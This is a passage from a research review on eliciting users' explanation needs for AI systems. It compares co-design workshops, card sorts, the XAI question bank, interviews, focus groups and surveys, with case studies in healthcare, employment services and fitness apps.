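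The suggestions have the same problem. A model can associate having a driving licence with finding work, but that doesn't show that this client would find work sooner if she learned to drive.

The workshop produced paper prototypes and no working system, though Weitz and colleagues write that they can now assess with OTT's developers whether the explanations are feasible. The consultants had no strong opinion about fairness. One said that they decide how to use the tool, so interpreting it was the bigger problem. But Weitz and colleagues cite research in which similar software was more likely to misclassify minority job seekers as high-risk. A consultant would need to know whether this applied to OTT before relying on a low score for a foreign client. No job seekers took part, and Weitz and colleagues recommend including them in future.

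### When researchers do the redesigning

Some projects use the word "co-design" although the researchers make the designs and users only comment on them. In *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, for example, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023) developed the explanation technique without users because they considered that stage too technical. They brought in health workers to test the first interface.

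The software predicts a patient's next diagnoses from earlier ones. The interface showed past diagnoses as dots on a timeline, coloured those that mattered to the prediction, and gave a written explanation that included medical codes. Forty-five health workers took part online, and the analysis covered 41 of them, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors. Each estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw the software's suggestion, and estimated again. They did this for one patient with the explanation and for another without it.

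Panigutti and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the suggestion, using a quantity called the weight of advice:

WOA = |F − I| / |A − I|

Here I is the initial estimate, F is the final estimate and A is the software's suggestion, which was always 100%. A nurse who goes from 40% to 60% has covered 20 of the 60 points between her first estimate and the suggestion, so her weight of advice is 0.33. The median weight was 0.33 with the explanation and 0.12 without it. A weight of 0.12 would take the same nurse from 40% to about 47%.

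Panigutti and colleagues interpret the difference as greater trust. The participants' own answers don't support this well, since neither their stated trust nor their intention to use the system differed significantly between the two versions. The test also included only patients for whom the prediction was right, so a nurse who accepted every suggestion without reading the explanation would have done very well. The result therefore can't show whether the explanation encourages overreliance.

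Participants complained about too much information and confusing codes, and many wanted a more textual explanation. The new interface, based on these comments, starts with a card for each patient that shows the predicted risk. A doctor can then click through to a plain-language explanation, the relevant diagnoses and finally the full history, which is the only step that shows the codes.

Many participants also wanted to know how reliable the software was, and one complained that it gave no "success rate information". The new interface reflects the requests about layout but, as Panigutti and colleagues describe it, contains no success rate. If the health workers had drawn the new screen themselves, some would probably have included the figure, and the researchers would have had to decide openly whether to remove it.

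The project then produced an interactive demonstration, but not a system in clinical use. Ten members of the project team compared the old and new interfaces against standard usability guidelines and preferred the new one in most respects. One of them found the terminology too technical. Panigutti and colleagues attributed this to the evaluators' lack of medical training, which is a good reason to have asked clinicians to do the evaluation.

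### A design that became a working screen

A more recent project did turn users' designs into software that other people used. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google chatbot that interviews patients and drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan. A physician has to review the draft before the patient receives any advice.

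To design the screen for this review, the researchers interviewed ten physicians with 6 to 30 years of experience for an hour each. The physicians talked about how they make clinical decisions and designed their ideal screen. They preferred a SOAP note, a standard medical format with sections for the patient's own account, measurements and findings, the assessment, and the plan. They also wanted to edit the note and read the original conversation between the chatbot and the patient. The researchers built a screen with these features.

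These requests are mostly for material to help check the draft, and few are about how the model works. Sporsem and colleagues call these "evaluative requirements" and think iterative prototyping and observation are the best ways to find them. The simple prediction graph in their study served the same purpose. The physicians in Vedadi and colleagues' study identified some of these requirements within an hour, perhaps because they were already used to reviewing colleagues' notes.

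Other physicians then used the screen in a randomised study with 60 simulated cases and actors as patients. The chatbot did better on most measures than two groups of human clinicians who did the same interviewing and note-writing. We can learn little about the screen from this result, because the reviewing physicians used it for all three groups. The researchers would have needed to compare it with a second screen to find out whether its design helped the physicians catch mistakes.

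An example from the study suggests why that comparison would be worth making. The chatbot's note for one patient did not mention that the next steps might require hospital care. A familiar format makes a note's contents easy to read, but nothing on the screen shows that information like this is missing.

A co-design project may produce a prototype before its explanations are ready. *Toward a human‐centric co‐design methodology for AI detection of differences* describes a co-designed prototype for detecting errors in radiotherapy. Expert users found some of its features highly desirable, but the explanation and certainty features needed further rounds of design.

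### How the materials steer participants

People can't design with kinds of explanation they have never heard of, so a session needs to introduce them. The introduction also suggests to participants what a good answer looks like.

The doctors in Naiseh and colleagues' sessions first heard what had gone wrong for 16 earlier participants. Some had skipped explanations that looked long or repetitive, and others had misread them or looked only for confirmation of what they already thought. The researchers then gave the doctors the cards with types of explanation and, before the sketching began, asked them not to limit themselves to those types.

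Many of the sketches nevertheless rearranged them. One doctor combined a list of influential inputs with a counterfactual and put a summary on top. Another built her design around influential inputs and similar cases. The four themes from the sessions were abstraction, control, cues and adaptation, all of which concern how to present an explanation. The doctors may have focused on presentation because they were content with the information on offer, or because the opening talk defined the problem as people failing to use explanations and so led them to make explanations easier to use. A talk about gaps in the model's data could have led to quite different sketches. Every session included the talk and the cards, so there is no way to tell how much they shaped the designs.

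The earlier participants used the mock-up without designing anything. One of them wondered aloud whether an experienced pharmacist had looked at the explanation. He could not have found out from any of the five types of explanation in the mock-up.

The AI-DEC participants saw two sets of suggestions, first the question bank and then the cards. None of the seven content cards covers the data used to train the system, but participants could add missing ideas on blank cards. H6 added ranked outcomes, and another radiologist added colour-coding for the system's uncertainty. However, both knew their software well, and four participants thought the deck would be hard to use for an unfamiliar system. Blank cards may therefore help least in a project where the software doesn't exist yet.

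In Estonia, the researchers steered the discussion through the vocabulary they supplied. The consultants often lacked words for the problems they wanted to describe, so the researchers offered five: explainability, trust, fairness, control and ethics. This got the discussion going, but, as with the aerospace cards, it is unsurprising that the same topics appear in the findings. The day may also have changed the consultants' opinion of OTT, since one said at the end that she would probably use it more. People may ask for different things after six hours of discussing a tool than they would have at the start.

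Researchers can also narrow the choice of explanations before a session begins. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, 2026) describes work on software that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care. Future users had seen 17 kinds of explanation in an earlier questionnaire, and the five they preferred went into a mock-up. Four physicians and four nurses then commented on the mock-up in separate groups.

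The physicians unanimously rejected one of the five, a post-hoc explanation that used simple rules to approximate how the model reached its recommendation. They understood the rules easily but thought the rules gave a false sense of security and could teach inexperienced staff unvalidated medical rules. Because of these objections, the researchers never showed the rules to the nurses. Both groups agreed at the end that the interface needed no further explanations. The physicians had seen other kinds earlier in the project, but the nurses had only heard a description of them, so the nurses' agreement is weak evidence that nothing was missing.

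Newer tools let participants produce a working interface by describing it to a generative AI system, but some of their ideas can be left out. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), participants mostly agreed that the AI system helped them express their design ideas (average rating 4.21 out of 5). But one participant, who had talked about explanations of health metrics and indicators of the AI's quality, prompted only for a workout tracker. Writing more prompts took time and effort. Researchers who looked only at the finished interface would miss this participant's need for explanations.

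An easy check is to have participants sketch before the introduction and again after it. An idea that appears only in the second sketch may have come from the cards, or the cards may have helped the participant express a need they already had. To help tell which, the researcher can ask about a recent case in which the participant lacked that information. If a loan officer can describe the applicant and what she did without the information, the need probably existed before the session.

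## What do users ask for that developers leave out?

Card sorts and co-design sessions are worth the trouble only if users bring up needs that developers would not have thought of themselves. To prove that they do, the bank's developers would list everything they think a loan officer must know about the software, including items they don't intend to provide, before anyone consults the officers. The officers would then make their own list without seeing the first. Suppose the officers list whether the software read the letter attached to the form. If the developers didn't list it, they missed that need. If they did list it but the screen doesn't show it, they knew about the need and left it out.

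Studies that compare developers with users are rare, and none of those described here had developers list in advance what they thought the system should explain. A few compare users' knowledge or questions with a substitute for that list, such as experts' account of how a system works or a catalogue of the questions that explanation techniques can answer.

### What experts knew and users didn't

*Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes work on the Freeletics Bodyweight Coach, a fitness app that chooses workouts for its users. After a workshop with the app's developers, the researchers wrote an account of how it worked, and the developers corrected the draft. According to this account, the strongest influences on a training plan are the athlete's performance class and a twelve-week cycle that alternates hard training with recovery. The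 app places each athlete in one of nine classes by comparing their workout times with those of similar athletes.

The researchers then interviewed 14 active users and had them draw how they thought the app worked. Most suspected that age, gender and past workout times played some part. None knew about the twelve-week cycle or that the app used six months of workout times to set their performance class. Some took the easy workouts as a sign of a poor plan and trained more than the app suggested. The company had also found users doing two or three days' workouts in one session, which can cause injury.

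These users needed to know about the training cycle but had no reason to ask about it. The comparison only shows what the experts knew and the users didn't, so it misses any need that the experts overlooked. The card sort that followed has the same limit, because its 11 participants chose from 19 cards that the researchers had written from the experts' account. The top-rated cards gave detailed explanations of performance class, training focus, workout times and training cycles.

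### A list built from techniques

The XAI question bank is a better substitute for a developers' list because it consists of questions a user might ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, started with existing explanation techniques and worked out which questions each could answer. For example, a list of influential inputs answers "why this prediction?" This gave them six categories: how the model works overall, why it made a prediction, why it didn't make another, what would happen if an input changed, what would produce a different result, and what could change without affecting the result. They added three more categories, covering the model's training data (input), what it produces (output) and its performance.

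They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different AI products. Each designer listed questions that users of their product would ask, then went through cards showing the categories, with a blank card for anything missing. Liao and colleagues collected 170 user questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 because these did not apply to AI products in general, and grouped the remaining 24 into five new questions.

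The 27% share of missed questions is a rough figure. Some of the 170 questions came up after the designers had seen the cards, which probably made those questions more similar to the cards. A question also counted as covered if it fit one of the categories, even if the original list contained nothing like it. For example, a question about how much data the model learned from counted as covered by "input". On the other hand, one of the 22 discarded questions asked for a summary of an article, which is not really a request for an explanation.

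Asterisks in the published bank mark the questions that came from the interviews. The table summarises the main requests that Liao and colleagues say went beyond the original list.

| Category | What the interviews brought up |
|---|---|
| Input | How much training data there was, whether it was biased or incomplete, and whether it covered important subgroups |
| Output | What the system can and can't do, how its output affects other parts of the system, and how to make the best use of it |
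| Performance | What kinds of mistakes the system makes, and whether it is good enough for a particular purpose |
| How the model works | Which inputs matter most, whether the model uses a particular input, and (from technical users) details of the model |
| Others | How the system changes over time and how users can change it, why it uses certain data, what a technical term means, and what other people's experience has been |

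Many of these requests concern the system's limits. For "why" questions, the designers complained more about the answers. One, who worked on a sales inventory tool, said LIME would attribute poor expected sales to a garment's boot cut but wouldn't show whether a skinny cut would sell better. Yet the designers recalled only three user questions about what would change a result, although many techniques can answer such questions. Liao and colleagues suggest that people may ask such questions more once they know the system can answer them.

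The interviews are better evidence of what the techniques lacked than of what developers overlooked. Liao and colleagues deliberately limited the original list to questions that existing techniques and general facts could answer, and used it to prompt discussion. No product team had proposed it as a complete account of users' needs. The designers also belonged to the product teams, so someone on the team already knew about each question they reported.

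The designers were speaking for users and may have misjudged them. They repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom, partly because they thought lay users would struggle to interpret accuracy figures. Some also thought small differences in accuracy would not matter because users would have to check the output anyway. But health workers in the study by Panigutti and colleagues asked how reliable their software was.

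### Testing the question bank with users

By May 2023, other publications had cited the question bank more than 400 times, but hardly anyone had tested it with users. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested it with 12 art historians. Each used an AI image-search tool for about 25 minutes to find pictures for their own research, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers did not prompt them to talk about explanations, so their questions came from the task. Three researchers then compared the transcripts with the bank's 49 questions and identified 11 questions that the bank did not include.

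The art historians wanted to know what a button did, which museum a picture came from and how many of a museum's pictures the tool could recommend. They were confused when the tool showed pictures before they had searched for anything. They wondered whether it learned from their behaviour and often asked who had made it.

The count of 11 missing questions depends partly on definitions, and another team might have reached a different number. The bank already included a question about the source of the data, but the researchers had decided that this meant training data, so they counted a question about a picture's museum as new. They also found that two existing questions, about how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is, often fitted the same remark.

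Sipos and colleagues also say that the original bank left out questions about usability because the available guidelines didn't tell designers how to act on them. They argue that a need should count whether or not anyone can meet it. That is a sensible rule for a list of needs, but people ask what a button does in any unfamiliar software, and a help page can tell them. The question about who made the tool is more interesting because the art historians connected it with reliability and responsibility, and no technique for explaining a model can answer it.

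### The kinds of information users want

Studies of other users suggest that many want help using a model's output as much as they want an explanation of the model. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The hour-long interviews included mock-ups of four kinds of explanation and a survey based on the question bank. People who knew a lot about AI or were especially interested in birds wanted more technical detail than the others, but all 20 wanted practical information that would help them work with the app. They planned to use explanations to take better photos and recordings, learn to identify birds themselves and decide when to believe the app.

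Two of the 20 participants hadn't known that Merlin used AI, so they could hardly have asked how its model worked. The sample probably had a larger share of enthusiasts than Merlin's users overall, since the researchers recruited through birding and AI chat groups, among other channels. The researchers also had no connection with Merlin's developers, so the study can't show whether the developers had already thought of these requests.

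The IBM designers gave the example of software that predicts a late delivery. If the cause is the weather, a supply-chain manager can do nothing about it, but if the cause is a minor problem, a quick phone call may fix it. The manager needs to know the cause as well as the prediction to decide what to do next.

Users need to know a system's **limits** before they start relying on it. *Hello AI* (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the pathologists wanted explanations of individual predictions and information about the system's capabilities, its limitations and what its makers had designed it to achieve. The design goal is easy to overlook, but it helps pathologists interpret alarms, because developers who want a system to miss as few tumours as possible usually have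 to accept more false alarms. A loan officer would similarly benefit from knowing whether the bank had set its software to avoid defaults even if that meant refusing good customers.

Pathologists in a related study, which Kim and colleagues also summarise, had controls for refining a search for similar medical images. They also used these controls to look for the software's limits, by testing how the search worked and telling the software's errors from their own. Their behaviour revealed a need that an interview might have missed.

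More recent interviews also suggest that clinicians care about performance, although the designers ranked it low. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on how to report performance and validation figures so that clinicians can understand them.

Users also ask for information about the case itself. The eight perfusionists in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* wanted the patient's history, medications and laboratory results in one place. They also liked the idea of a live record of what the surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses were doing. The paper acknowledges that conventional software could provide much of this without AI. Perfusionists still need the information to judge a recommendation, but a developer who considered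 only how to explain the model would have no reason to include it.

The perfusionists preferred decision trees to probability tables and counterfactuals. One said the tree "allows me to construct my own decision making as well". But experts had written both the imaginary system's recommendations and the trees by hand, so each tree could show the actual reasons for its recommendation. A tree for an opaque model would be a post-hoc approximation, like the one the physicians in the ventilator study rejected, so the perfusionists' preference may not apply to the system eventually built.

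People also ask for **ways to correct the system**. Some perfusionists wanted to hide suggestions or send them for manual review, and one warned of "a lot of resistance" if they had to respond to every suggestion. The bird-app users wanted to give the developers useful feedback. An IBM designer described users who needed to correct the system's wrong assumption about a project's phase, which they could do only if they knew what it had assumed.

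These studies contain less evidence about users' need to explain a decision to somebody else. The perfusionists wanted to review explanations after surgery, when the team discusses how the operation went. A clearer example is the Estonian consultant who would not use a prediction she couldn't explain to a client. Most of the other participants were trying to understand a system for their own use, so the studies may underestimate this need.

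### Did developers miss these needs?

Asking users can reveal needs that developers overlooked, but it won't help much if developers already know about a need and have decided not to meet it. The IBM interviews suggest the second case is common. Users of every product asked why the system had made a particular decision, and designers often ranked such questions at the top. Yet only 37.5% of the products explained individual decisions.

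The designers gave several reasons for leaving explanations out. Companies wanted to protect proprietary data or avoid legal and marketing problems, and teams with a release schedule were reluctant to spend the time. Sometimes no available technique could produce the explanations users wanted. Explanations could also interrupt users' work, and doctors told one designer that not breaking their workflow mattered most to them. Another designer feared that a product could become a "victim of trying to be too transparent" if users rejected it because its reasons looked wrong.

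The fitness app was a similar case. Its developers knew about the training cycle, and the company had signs that people misunderstood the app, since some users had already called customer service to ask the "human" coaches they imagined behind it for better workouts. Finding out what to explain and designing the new screens took eight people six months of weekly work. Eiband and colleagues acknowledge that not every company will want to pay for this.

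Developers may also be trying to satisfy someone other than the user. Liao and colleagues note that product teams often worry that users trust a system too little, and that they want explanations to increase adoption. A team with this aim has good reason to show persuasive evidence for a recommendation but little reason to show when the system fails. At the bank, the manager who buys the software may want quick decisions, while the officer wants grounds for overruling a bad recommendation. But none of these studies examined what buyers had asked for, so it isn't clear how much this affects what developers leave out.

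The most direct comparison of developers and users in this report took place in a Zurich intensive care unit. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed the design of software that predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the brain that can occur after a haemorrhage. It reports 112 participants, only four of whom were developers. That total is the sum of 95 survey responses, six people in a focus group and 11 interviews, so it may count some people twice.

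The developers believed that clinicians had to "understand what the model is doing", so the prototype showed a Shapley value, the share of a prediction attributed to one input, for each laboratory result over time. One physician said, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." This physician wanted to know what the staff had done on a day when the predicted risk was high, and whether the patient had then developed the condition. Another doctor wanted to enter findings from the physical examination, such as a patient's inability to move an arm, because the software had no access to them.

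Like the cerebral palsy team that Sporsem and colleagues followed, the developers here do seem to have misjudged what clinicians needed, even though the project had already surveyed clinicians and held a focus group. Clinicians had agreed at the start that explanations were important, but that didn't tell the developers which explanations would be useful. However, the physician who rejected the laboratory values thought that the factors behind the patient's baseline risk made sense, and these included severity scales that clinicians already used.

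In other cases, the team understood a request but could not meet it. Clinicians wanted the predictions alongside the patient's full records, but the hospital's records system did not allow that integration. The physician also asked whether giving a drug to reduce pressure in the skull would lower the risk. The model could not be used to answer this because, like the Estonian employment software, it had learned only associations. Entering a lower creatinine value could reduce the predicted risk without making the patient any safer, so the team had a good reason not to let clinicians experiment with the inputs. But a physician who wants to use the score to choose a treatment still needs to know that it can't predict the treatment's effect.

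## Does the way of asking change the answer?

Even after a survey and a focus group, the developers in Zurich chose explanations that a physician had no use for. Interviews or a few days of watching clinicians work might have served them better. To find out how much the method matters, researchers have to ask about the same software in several ways and compare the answers.

### One program, three methods

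Obaidi and colleagues compared focus groups, interviews and a survey at a large German IT consulting company whose employees used a web-based program for personnel management. Two focus groups (moderated discussions) of six people each met at the company's offices. Eighteen employees gave individual interviews online. Of the 895 people who started the online survey, 277 finished it, and the researchers kept 188 responses.

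One requirements engineer sorted the answers into categories and decided which ones expressed the same need, asking a colleague when unsure. Most of the categories came from *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (Droste, Deters and colleagues, 2024). They cover how to operate a program, why it behaves as it does, what its specialist terms mean, privacy and security, and the user interface.

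One focus group and nine of the interviewees saw these categories at the start. The other focus group, the other nine interviewees and everyone in the survey answered open questions before seeing the categories. The table gives the results for the people who answered the open questions first.

| Categories shown late | Interviews | Focus group | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 6 | 188 |
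| Distinct needs | 133 | 27 | 364 |
| Distinct needs per person | 14.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Staff hours | 11 h 35 min | 6 h 4 min | 39 h 1 min |
| Distinct needs per staff hour | 11.5 | 4.5 | 9.3 |

The last row is the counts divided by the hours. Obaidi and colleagues print these rates in hours-and-minutes notation, so 11.5 appears as 11:29, and in their text they misread 12:42 (12.7 needs per hour) as 12.42.

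Interviews produced many more needs per person than the survey, but only slightly more per hour. The hours cover the time participants and moderators spent in the sessions, but not the time spent sorting the answers afterwards. They also exclude the time of 89 people who finished the survey but whose answers the researchers discarded. If those people took as long as the others, including their time would lower the survey's rate to about 6.3 needs per hour.

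Some of the 89 had written that they had no explanation needs, which is a valid answer, but Obaidi and colleagues treated it as irrelevant. Counting everyone who finished the survey would reduce the average from 1.9 needs per person to 1.3.

The published session lengths are also inconsistent. Interviews with late categories lasted 38 minutes on average according to the results table, but 16 minutes according to the description of the method. The shorter figure would raise the interviews' rate to about 28 needs per hour. Focus groups are longer in the description than in the table, so the order of the methods stays the same.

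Counting distinct needs per person puts a large survey at a disadvantage, because later respondents often repeat earlier answers. But even with repeats included, participants averaged 16.3 needs in interviews, 4.7 in the focus group and 2.5 in the survey, so repetition explains little of the gap. Survey respondents can stop after two answers, with no interviewer to ask what else was unclear.

Repeated answers are also useful because they can help a company decide what to fix first. One need came up 17 times in the survey, and nine interviews can't provide this kind of information.

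The focus groups did worst, but there were only two of them, and the members of one knew each other much better than the members of the other. In a different study by Droste and colleagues, which used the same categories, focus groups produced about ten needs per person in an hour. How well a focus group does may therefore depend a lot on its members and the software they discuss.

### Open questions first, categories second

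Showing the categories late brought in more needs than showing them first.

| Distinct needs | Open questions only | Categories from the start | Open questions, then categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews (9 people per version) | 96 | 105 | 133 |
| Focus groups (6 people per version) | 19 | 23 | 27 |
| Survey (188 people) | 327 | not tried | 364 |

The first and last columns describe the same people before and after they saw the categories. Obaidi and colleagues suggest that showing people the categories early limits what they think of, while showing them later helps people add to what they have already said. An employee who is asked an open question first starts from whatever has annoyed her about the program, but if she sees the list first, she may look for one example under each heading and then stop.

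In the interviews, extra time does not explain the difference. Both versions took about 20 minutes to introduce the subject and collect needs. The nine people who began with open questions had already named 96 needs in less than 11 minutes, nearly as many as the other nine named in the full 20. The focus groups are harder to interpret because the group that saw the categories late had seven more minutes.

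Still, Obaidi and colleagues ran no significance tests, and different people took part in the two versions, so two or three talkative interviewees could account for the difference of 28 needs. Comparing the same nine people before and after they saw the categories avoids this problem. After seeing them, the nine added 37 needs. Of these, 13 concerned the program's specialist terms and content and 7 its user interface, both of which they had already raised. Three concerned security and privacy, which none of them had mentioned before. Some of the 37 might have come up without the categories, because the interviewer asked again.

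This result supports holding an open round before a card sort, although Obaidi and colleagues did not test card sorts or co-design sessions.

Written descriptions of a program can also replace an interviewer. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026) gave 13 employees of the German grid operator Avacon Netz twelve use cases, tables that list step by step what a user and a program do. The employees could write what they needed explained beside each step. In 40 to 50 minutes they recorded 153 needs, about 12 each, which is close to the numbers from the interviews.

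The tables affected which needs people reported. Sixty-seven of the 153 needs concerned the system's behaviour, which the tables describe in sentences such as "the system does...". Only one concerned the user interface, which the tables don't show. In the survey at the consulting company, where people had the real program in mind, 62 of the 364 needs concerned the interface. A developer who relied on the tables alone might conclude that the interface needed no explanation.

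### How many needs did all three methods miss?

Obaidi and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how many needs they missed, though they don't make one themselves. The estimate uses a method biologists use to count fish. The biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch. If a fifth of the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

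Here the survey is the first catch and the interviews are the second. According to Obaidi and colleagues' diagram of the overlaps, 25 needs came up in both the survey and the interviews but not in the focus group, and one came up in all three. That makes 26 in common. The totals agree with this: 336 of the survey's 364 needs came up nowhere else, which leaves 28, made up of these 26 and two that the survey shared only with the focus group. The estimate for all needs is then:

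N ≈ 364 × 133 / 26 ≈ 1,860

The three methods together produced 493 distinct needs, so on this estimate they missed nearly three-quarters.

The formula assumes that a need from the survey is no more likely than any other to come up in the interviews. This is doubtful, and the error could go either way. A need that many employees share is likely to come up in both, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The two methods may also attract different kinds of need, which would make the overlap smaller and the estimate too high. Terms and content, for example, made up 41% of the needs from the interviews and 28% of those from the survey.

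The result also depends heavily on how the engineer matched the answers. "Why do I have only 12 days of leave?" and "How does the program calculate leave?" could count as one need or two. Nobody checked whether a second person would have matched the answers the same way. If the engineer missed as many matches as they found, the overlap would be 52 and the estimate about 930.

The same calculation using the employees' answers from before they saw the categories gives 327 × 96 / 25, or about 1,260. They are very unlikely to have gained 600 more needs during ten minutes of extra questions, so the estimate only illustrates how much a team could miss and should not be used as a count.

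Obaidi and colleagues take the small overlap between the interviews and the survey as evidence that each method captures different needs. But the nine interviewees also had few needs in common, since 133 of the 147 they named were distinct. A second set of nine interviews might therefore have overlapped with the first as little as the survey did. To show that the method caused the difference, the researchers would have to compare the overlap between interviews and survey with the overlap between two sets of interviews.

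Burgath and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Hornbæk and colleagues in which usability experts inspected written use cases and other people tried out the software while thinking aloud. The two methods had 24% of the problem types in common, compared with under 6% for the survey and interviews on personnel software. However, the two studies may have sorted their findings at different levels of detail, and broad problem types are easier to match than single needs.

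### Two opposite biases

These counts include only needs that people said they had. People who have never used a system may find it hard to say anything useful, and the two obvious ways of asking them lead to opposite errors.

One way to ask is to offer people a particular explanation and ask whether they want it, which invites the "why-not mentality". Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, note that an open question avoids this problem but introduces hypothetical bias, because people have to imagine which explanations they would have wanted, and they judge imagined situations less accurately than real ones.

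A bank that asks its loan officers "Would you like to see the software's error rate?" will probably hear yes from nearly all of them. If it asks "What would you like to know about the software?" before anyone has used it, some may say "how it works", because that sounds like a sensible thing to ask about AI. Neither answer shows what information an officer will lack when the screen shows a refusal and the officer has a phone call in five minutes.

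Hypothetical bias is worst for software that doesn't exist yet. A need for explanation usually arises when something confuses the user. Deters, Droste and Schneider (2024), in *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation*, call it unreasonable to ask people where a future system will confuse them. The form of the answer can also matter. Riveiro and Thill (2022) found that people's preferences among explanations of a text classifier differed between multiple-choice and free-text answers.

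Asking about real events reduces guesswork because people have to remember instead of imagine. Droste and colleagues asked people what they had needed explained when they used software in the past. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues had 66 people name the last three programs they had used and describe what had been unclear in each. Participants in both studies may have forgotten small difficulties or ones they solved quickly.

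Another approach is to provide the explanations and record which ones people open. In an earlier experiment, Deters and other colleagues made explanations available at every point in a program. Opening one takes some effort, so people have a reason to be selective. But somebody has to write all the explanations in advance, which is impractical for a large system.

In *Toward Personalized XAI*, a 2019 study of a tutoring system, six users received one to three hints each and never looked at the explanations for them. Several said the hints were already clear enough. If researchers had asked them in advance whether they would like explanations, some might well have said yes.

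But people sometimes don't open an explanation they need. According to *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), people avoid explanations they expect to be unpleasant, redundant or unlikely to change what they do. An officer with thirty files to finish might ignore a note about the bank's past lending for these reasons, even if the note would have changed her decision.

Researchers can also watch for signs of confusion. Deters, Droste and Schneider gave nine people tasks in Excel, three of which they designed to create a need for explanation. They checked screen recordings for long pauses, odd mouse movements and wrong inputs. Five of the nine showed such signs when they had to rotate text by 45 degrees, and seven did when a graph came out differently from the picture in the instructions.

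The third task gave instructions for creating a pivot table but didn't explain what one is. The researchers expected the unfamiliar term to cause trouble, but nobody showed any sign of confusion. People could apparently follow the steps without knowing what they were making, which was enough for the task but wouldn't be enough to check whether the table was right. A recording can show confusion, but someone who misunderstands and carries on confidently looks much like someone who understands.

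### Nine infants and a bare prediction

The cerebral palsy team that Sporsem and colleagues followed first asked clinicians what they needed and learned almost nothing useful. Clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder, with confidence only when a child is between one and two years old, although earlier treatment helps more. They rely on long experience of watching infants move, and one described the result as a "gut feeling". The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words.

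The team asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the model. The clinicians struggled to answer, even with mock-ups in front of them. They had little experience of AI and were focused on their patients. The team didn't have the money to build several explanations and compare them in a laboratory instead.

Instead, it showed the clinicians predictions with no explanation, hoping that their questions would reveal what was missing. The head of the clinic allowed a test with ten infants, and the team recruited nine. As a precaution, the clinicians examined each infant and decided on further care before they saw the prediction. Tor Sporsem, the study's first author, spent 73 hours observing the clinicians. The researchers also interviewed members of the team and sat in on ten of its meetings.

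For the first infant, the model predicted a 1% risk and the clinicians agreed with a shrug, so the team learned little. For the second, the model again predicted 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried and had decided to see the child again in three months. One of them, a specialist called Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike".

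The team then spent three days observing how the clinicians reached their decisions. Three of the clinicians disagreed about a video of another infant. The one who suspected cerebral palsy played a ten-second stretch to her two colleagues, pointed at the screen and made a questioning noise. They looked doubtful. She replayed it, and after the third viewing both said they saw it too. None of them had said what "it" was, so an interview about their criteria would probably not have revealed how they came to agree.

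The developers tried to make the same process possible with the model. They added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window of the video, so that clinicians could replay the parts where the risk was high. When the model gave the third infant an 8% risk, Hanne went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the graph rose. She and a colleague noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence without other signs.

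Most of the remaining cases went smoothly because the clinicians and the model largely agreed. But for the eighth infant, the model predicted a 76% risk after the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and carried out a standard assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to follow the child more closely.

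The team took this as evidence that the graph worked, because the clinicians had used their expertise to examine a prediction they disagreed with. Sporsem and colleagues do not report whether the infant turned out to have cerebral palsy, so it isn't clear whether the model had flagged a real problem or caused unnecessary worry.

### Evaluative requirements

The two XAI specialists' techniques were meant to show what patterns the model had found, but the clinicians wanted to check the model's prediction against their own judgement. Sporsem and colleagues call this an evaluative requirement. Such a requirement specifies what evidence an AI system must show, and what users must be able to do with that evidence, so that they can form and test their own hypotheses by comparing the system's output with their own assessment.

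The idea builds on a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller. Miller objected to systems that recommend one answer and justify it, because users tend either to accept the answer too readily or to dismiss it. He proposed showing evidence for and against several possible answers instead. For a suspicious patch of skin, such a system would list the plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and let the doctor choose. The cerebral palsy software does only part of this, because it still gives a single overall risk and clinicians have to find the evidence against it themselves.

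In the loan example, an evaluative requirement could be that the software mark the bank statement entries that raised an applicant's predicted risk and let the officer open them. The officer might then see that three bad months came before one large payment from a client. The phrase "irregular income" would describe the same months but give the officer much less to check.

The graph shows when the model predicted a high risk but not why. The clenched fist was the clinicians' own interpretation, and the prediction could have been based on something else in those 30 seconds. Sporsem and colleagues warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians project their own reasoning onto the model and then trust it more than they should. When the model's prediction differs from their own assessment, they may assume they overlooked something instead of asking whether the model is wrong. Hanne's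 reaction to the eighth infant is consistent with this worry, although she went back to the video and still concluded that there were no clear signs.

As a precaution, the clinicians always formed their own judgement before they saw the model's prediction, which may also have helped the graph succeed. In routine use they might see the prediction first, and knowing that the model predicts 76% may change how they examine the child. Replaying videos also takes time, and a hospital that bought the software to save time might not allow it.

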